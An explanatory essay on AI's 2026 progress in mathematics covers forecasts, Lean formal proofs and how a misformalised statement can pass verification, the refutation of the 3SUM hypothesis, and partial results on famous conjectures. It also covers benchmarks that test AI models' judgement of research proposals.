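Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked another set of predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly right, at 40 per cent against an actual score of 40.7. These forecasters had a shorter period to predict, and they had recently seen the FrontierMath score jump from 2 to 24 per cent. They were still 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills and about 13 points too low on computer use.

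Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and they are not independent, because a single unexpected acceleration in AI would make all of them too low. They show that people underestimated AI over these 18 months, but not that people usually do. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Anyone who predicted an upheaval in the job market from the success in mathematics would have been wrong so far.

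Extrapolation probably worked better in mathematics than elsewhere, partly because a system that can check proofs can discard the invalid ones and keep trying.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, with a program that checks them. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof breaks every line into steps so basic that a computer can verify them, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Lean rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps.

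People can accept a proof that passes Lean's checker without trusting its author or even reading it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, the shortest Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis so far has 76,000 lines, down from 17.4 million in the first version. Both versions establish the theorem equally well, but people are more likely to learn something from the shorter one.

Human checking of proofs is less reliable than it may seem. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. Lean verified the result only in November 2026. The company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers when it used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem whose proof no single person had fully understood. All the errors were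 minor and correctable, but the formal version was still more reliable than the papers.

Lean can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and writes it like this:

For every whole number N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, such that (q − p)² ≤ 4.

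This formulation is correct in ordinary arithmetic. The primes above 2 are all odd, so two different ones differ by at least 2, and the condition allows a difference of at most 2. But if the author declares p and q as natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 7 − 11 is 0. One can then take any two primes above N, call the larger one p, and get (q − p)² = 0. The statement now follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the conjecture would remain open.

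A person has to catch such mistakes by reading the statement and its definitions, which takes far less time than reading the proof. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In May 2026, a Meta project that was supposed to have formalised 26 textbooks turned out to contain many errors. But experts who examined Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September concluded that it was sound.

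In its release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof "could have issues". By 10 October there had been three withdrawals and 14 repairs, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. A year after the Erdős posts, the company and its readers were treating unchecked proofs as provisional. This is the opposite of what the claim predicts, since the machine's record had become far more impressive by then.

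Lean also cannot measure whether a theorem is useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand mathematics, because people find uses for new ideas after other mathematicians have absorbed them. That requires someone to understand the 372 papers, unless people leave that to AI as well.

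### The 3SUM hypothesis

A result from the same week shows how little a complete answer can change in practice. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. Take the list −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 8, already in order. A standard method fixes the first number, −7, and looks for two others that add up to 7:

1. It starts from both ends of the rest of the list. −3 + 8 = 5 is too small, so it moves the left end up to 1.
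2. 1 + 8 = 9 is too large, so it moves the right end down to 5.
3. 1 + 5 = 6 is too small, so it moves the left end up to 2.
4. 2 + 5 = 7, so −7, 2 and 5 are a solution.

If this fails, the method fixes the next number and starts again. For a list of n numbers, each pass takes up to about n steps and there are up to n passes, so the total grows as n². The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. Computer scientists used it as evidence that many other problems are hard, by showing that a much faster method for one of them would yield a much faster one for 3SUM.

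*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The proof gives a method whose running time grows as n to the power 1.9992.

The new method reduces the number of steps by a factor of n to the power 0.0008, where n is the length of the list. For a list of a million numbers, that factor is about 1.011, or roughly 1 per cent fewer steps. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The real saving may be smaller still, because these figures ignore any extra work the new method does at each step.

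The proof is still complete, because the question was whether an exponent below 2 is possible, and the answer is yes. Arguments that other problems are hard because 3SUM is hard no longer have a basis, although the result does not itself provide fast methods for those problems. But a programmer who heard that AI had "broken the 3SUM barrier" and expected software to run faster would have confused the formal question with a practical one.

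### Almost all cases

OpenAI's work on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, by contrast, covers an enormous range of cases but does not settle it.

The conjecture is about elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ − x. It links the number of points on the curve whose coordinates are fractions to the behavior of a certain function at a single point. Each curve has a family of "quadratic twists", made by putting a whole number d in front of y², as in 5y² = x³ − x. According to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to the best-known problems in the October release, two of the results together establish the full formula for almost all twists of every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. Neither result had a Lean proof at the time.

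"Almost all" here means precisely that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as d grows. There can still be infinitely many exceptions. For instance, almost all whole numbers are not perfect squares, even though there are infinitely many squares. About one in a thousand numbers up to a million is a square, and about one in a million up to a trillion.

The exceptions may also be the cases mathematicians most want. A curve's rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate the rest. One of the two results also proves a 1979 conjecture by Dorian Goldfeld, which in its usual modern form says that half of the twists have rank 0, half have rank 1, and those of rank 2 or more make up a share that approaches zero. A theorem about almost all twists can therefore be true without covering any curve of rank 2 or more. Bar-Hillel had made a similar point about the last few ambiguous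 words in a translated sentence.

OpenAI also published partial results on the Hodge conjecture, which asks when certain features of a geometric shape come from algebraic equations. In late November 2026, Yam News still listed both conjectures among the unsolved Millennium Prize problems.

Mathematicians can easily distinguish such partial results from full solutions because they have a standard way of describing them. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) labels 243 of its 500 problems "Open · subcases solved". Doctors and investors have no equivalent label for a system that gives good advice on part of a problem. However, the accuracy of the mathematical labels depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for existing results. ProofAtlas has separately dated status notes for only 148 of the 500 problems, and the trouble with the Erdős problems started with a label that nobody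 had updated.

### Choosing between research proposals

The models that succeed in mathematics seem to be much weaker at judging which research is worth doing, so their success may not be a sign of general scientific ability. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this judgement on AI safety research. They had the model Claude Opus 4.6 generate proposals, and experienced researchers scored each from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. In the finished test, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs, all chosen because the researchers were strongly confident about them. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50.

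In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below chance.

With only 92 pairs, luck strongly affects the scores. A model that guessed at random would score 60 per cent or more about one time in 25, so even the best result is not far above guessing. For the same reason, a score somewhat below 50 per cent does not mean that a model is worse than guessing. The gap between the models and the human figure is too large to be due to luck.

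The labels may not be a fair standard, because they record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. As in the studies of Watson's agreement with doctors, a model would lose points for disagreeing with the experts even when its judgment was better.

A simple calculation limits how far this can excuse the models. Let *r* be the share of pairs in which the label picks the better proposal, and *m* the share in which the model does. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in this share of pairs:

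*r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *m*)

With *r* at 0.7 and *m* at 0.9, the model and the labels agree 66 per cent of the time, so an excellent model would look mediocre. But they can agree exactly 50 per cent of the time only if *r* or *m* is itself 50 per cent. A model that scores near chance is therefore either guessing or being tested against labels unrelated to quality. The second explanation is hard to believe when the labels come from experienced researchers who felt sure of their choices. The 77 per cent figure does not rule it out, though, since people can agree because they follow the same fashions.

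Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the researchers were confident after discussion. This gave them cleaner labels but left out the close calls that a funder would most want help with, and the models might do better or worse on those. The test is a fair measure of whether a model would choose as experienced researchers do, but a much less certain measure of whether it would choose research that succeeds.

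Models do far better when they are judged by the outcome of an experiment. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate program, the same for every model, wrote the code. The score depended on how much computing a model needed to match the best human expert who tried that problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be slight or very large. However, Sherburn had chosen the problems in advance.

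In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what scientists published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches.

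On this evidence, a laboratory would be making a mistake if it let a model choose its research program because the model had proved famous theorems. The models excel when given a problem with a definite test, but do worse at choosing which problems deserve the effort. Part of that difference may come from the measurements. A proof or an experiment can show that a model was right when every expert expected otherwise, whereas a model would get little credit on *IdeaTaste* for an excellent idea that nobody published in 2026.
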